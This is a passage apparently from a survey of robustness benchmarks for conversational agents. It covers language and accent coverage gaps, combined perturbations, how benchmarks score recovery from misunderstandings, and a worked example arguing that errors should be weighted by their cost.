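Translating an English benchmark would not be enough to test robustness in another language, because some perturbations depend on the writing system. Changing capitalization did the most damage in the Amazon suite, but Chinese has no capital letters. People who type Chinese by pronunciation tend to choose a wrong character that sounds right, which is closer to a speech recognition error than to hitting the wrong key. Sengupta and colleagues also note that lists of real misspellings produce natural tests but don't carry over well to new languages.

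The benchmarks also cover little variety within English. Peng and colleagues accepted only workers in the United States for RADDLE's rewordings and typos. No benchmark in the tables has a separate test for dialect, for the grammar of non-native speakers, or for code-switching, where a speaker moves between languages within a conversation or even a single sentence, as a user in Singapore or Miami might.

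Accents have slightly better coverage. SpokenWOZ's callers probably include many non-native speakers, but its main scores combine all callers. τ-Voice tests accents separately, using synthetic voices. Ray and colleagues warn that callers with speech impediments may also get worse service, but none of τ-Voice's separate conditions tests this. For a public service, which can't choose its callers, these gaps are probably more serious than any type of typo the benchmarks omit.

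### What happens when difficulties coincide?

Ten types of perturbation make 45 possible pairs, and the benchmarks cover only a few of them. Noise-LLM mixes different kinds of text noise, the non-collaborative users combine two behaviours, and τ-Voice combines noise, accents and turn-taking.

Their results don't suggest a general rule for how difficulties combine. On MultiWOZ, most pairs of difficult behaviours lower performance by about twice the sum of their separate losses. In τ-Voice's retail tasks, the separate losses add up to 23 points on average, but all three difficulties together lower the score by only 17. The combined loss is also smaller than the sum for each individual model. One explanation is that the losses overlap, since a call that has already failed because of an accent can't fail again because of an interruption. With 114 tasks, though, the 6-point difference could also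 be partly due to chance.

All these mixtures perturb only the user's side of the conversation. No benchmark in the tables reports results for an agent that mishears a name, searches for it, and gets a timeout. That combination could be much worse than either problem alone, because the agent may attribute the failure to the timeout and never check the name.

### Can the system recover from a misunderstanding?

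People often clear up a misunderstanding in the next sentence, but tests that replay recorded conversations can't measure whether a system can do the same. Live tests allow recovery but mostly don't score it, so an agent that books the wrong train and then corrects the mistake can score the same as one that booked the right one the first time.

AgentNoiseBench has a stricter criterion, alongside its ordinary scores:

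success = (every step valid) × (final outcome correct)

Each bracket is 1 or 0. Wang and colleagues use this stricter criterion to exclude correct outcomes that an agent reached by luck or faulty reasoning. It also gives 0 to an agent that follows a misleading note, realises the mistake and finishes the task correctly, so it doesn't record the recovery. Ordinary scoring counts that run as a success without recording the mistake.

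In TRACE, Ivry and colleagues propose measuring recovery directly, as the share of recovery attempts that are completed. An attempt starts when the agent asks for clarification or the user corrects it, and is complete when the agent uses the answer or correction to continue the task. In their invented example, six of eight attempts are completed, a rate of 75 percent. They warn against ranking recovery strategies by this rate alone, because agents may face different errors. An agent that makes only hard-to-fix mistakes will have a low rate even if it makes very few.

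Some existing tests cover parts of recovery from misunderstandings. Ivry and colleagues mention Interactive ASR, which checks whether spoken feedback corrects a transcript, and τ-Elicit, which follows a value from the conversation to its final entry in the database. τ-Elicit seems the closest to a full test of recovery, though a correct entry alone doesn't show whether there was a misunderstanding to recover from.

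### Do all errors cost the same?

Most of the scores count all errors equally, however serious they are. Under JGA, a dialogue state is wrong whether it omits a preference for free parking or has the wrong arrival date. In τ-bench, an agent that does nothing and an agent that cancels the wrong flight both score 0.

Suppose two agents each fail on 10 of 100 bookings. Handing a customer to staff costs £3, and buying the wrong ticket costs £80.

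| Agent | Success rate | Handed over | Wrong tickets | Cost of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 9 | 1 | £107 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 9 | £723 |

A robustness test that reports only success rate would give them the same score. It could also miss the main effect of noise. If noise turned half of A's handovers into wrong tickets, A's success rate would stay at 90 percent, but its costs would rise several times over.

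None of the fifteen benchmarks weights errors by cost in its main score. CheckDST does separate invented names from other errors, and TRACE counts prohibited actions separately from unfinished tasks, but TRACE doesn't rank them by severity. Costs vary between companies, so a public benchmark can't set weights that suit everyone. It could still report the number of handovers, wrong actions and unfinished tasks under each perturbation, so that readers can apply their own weights.
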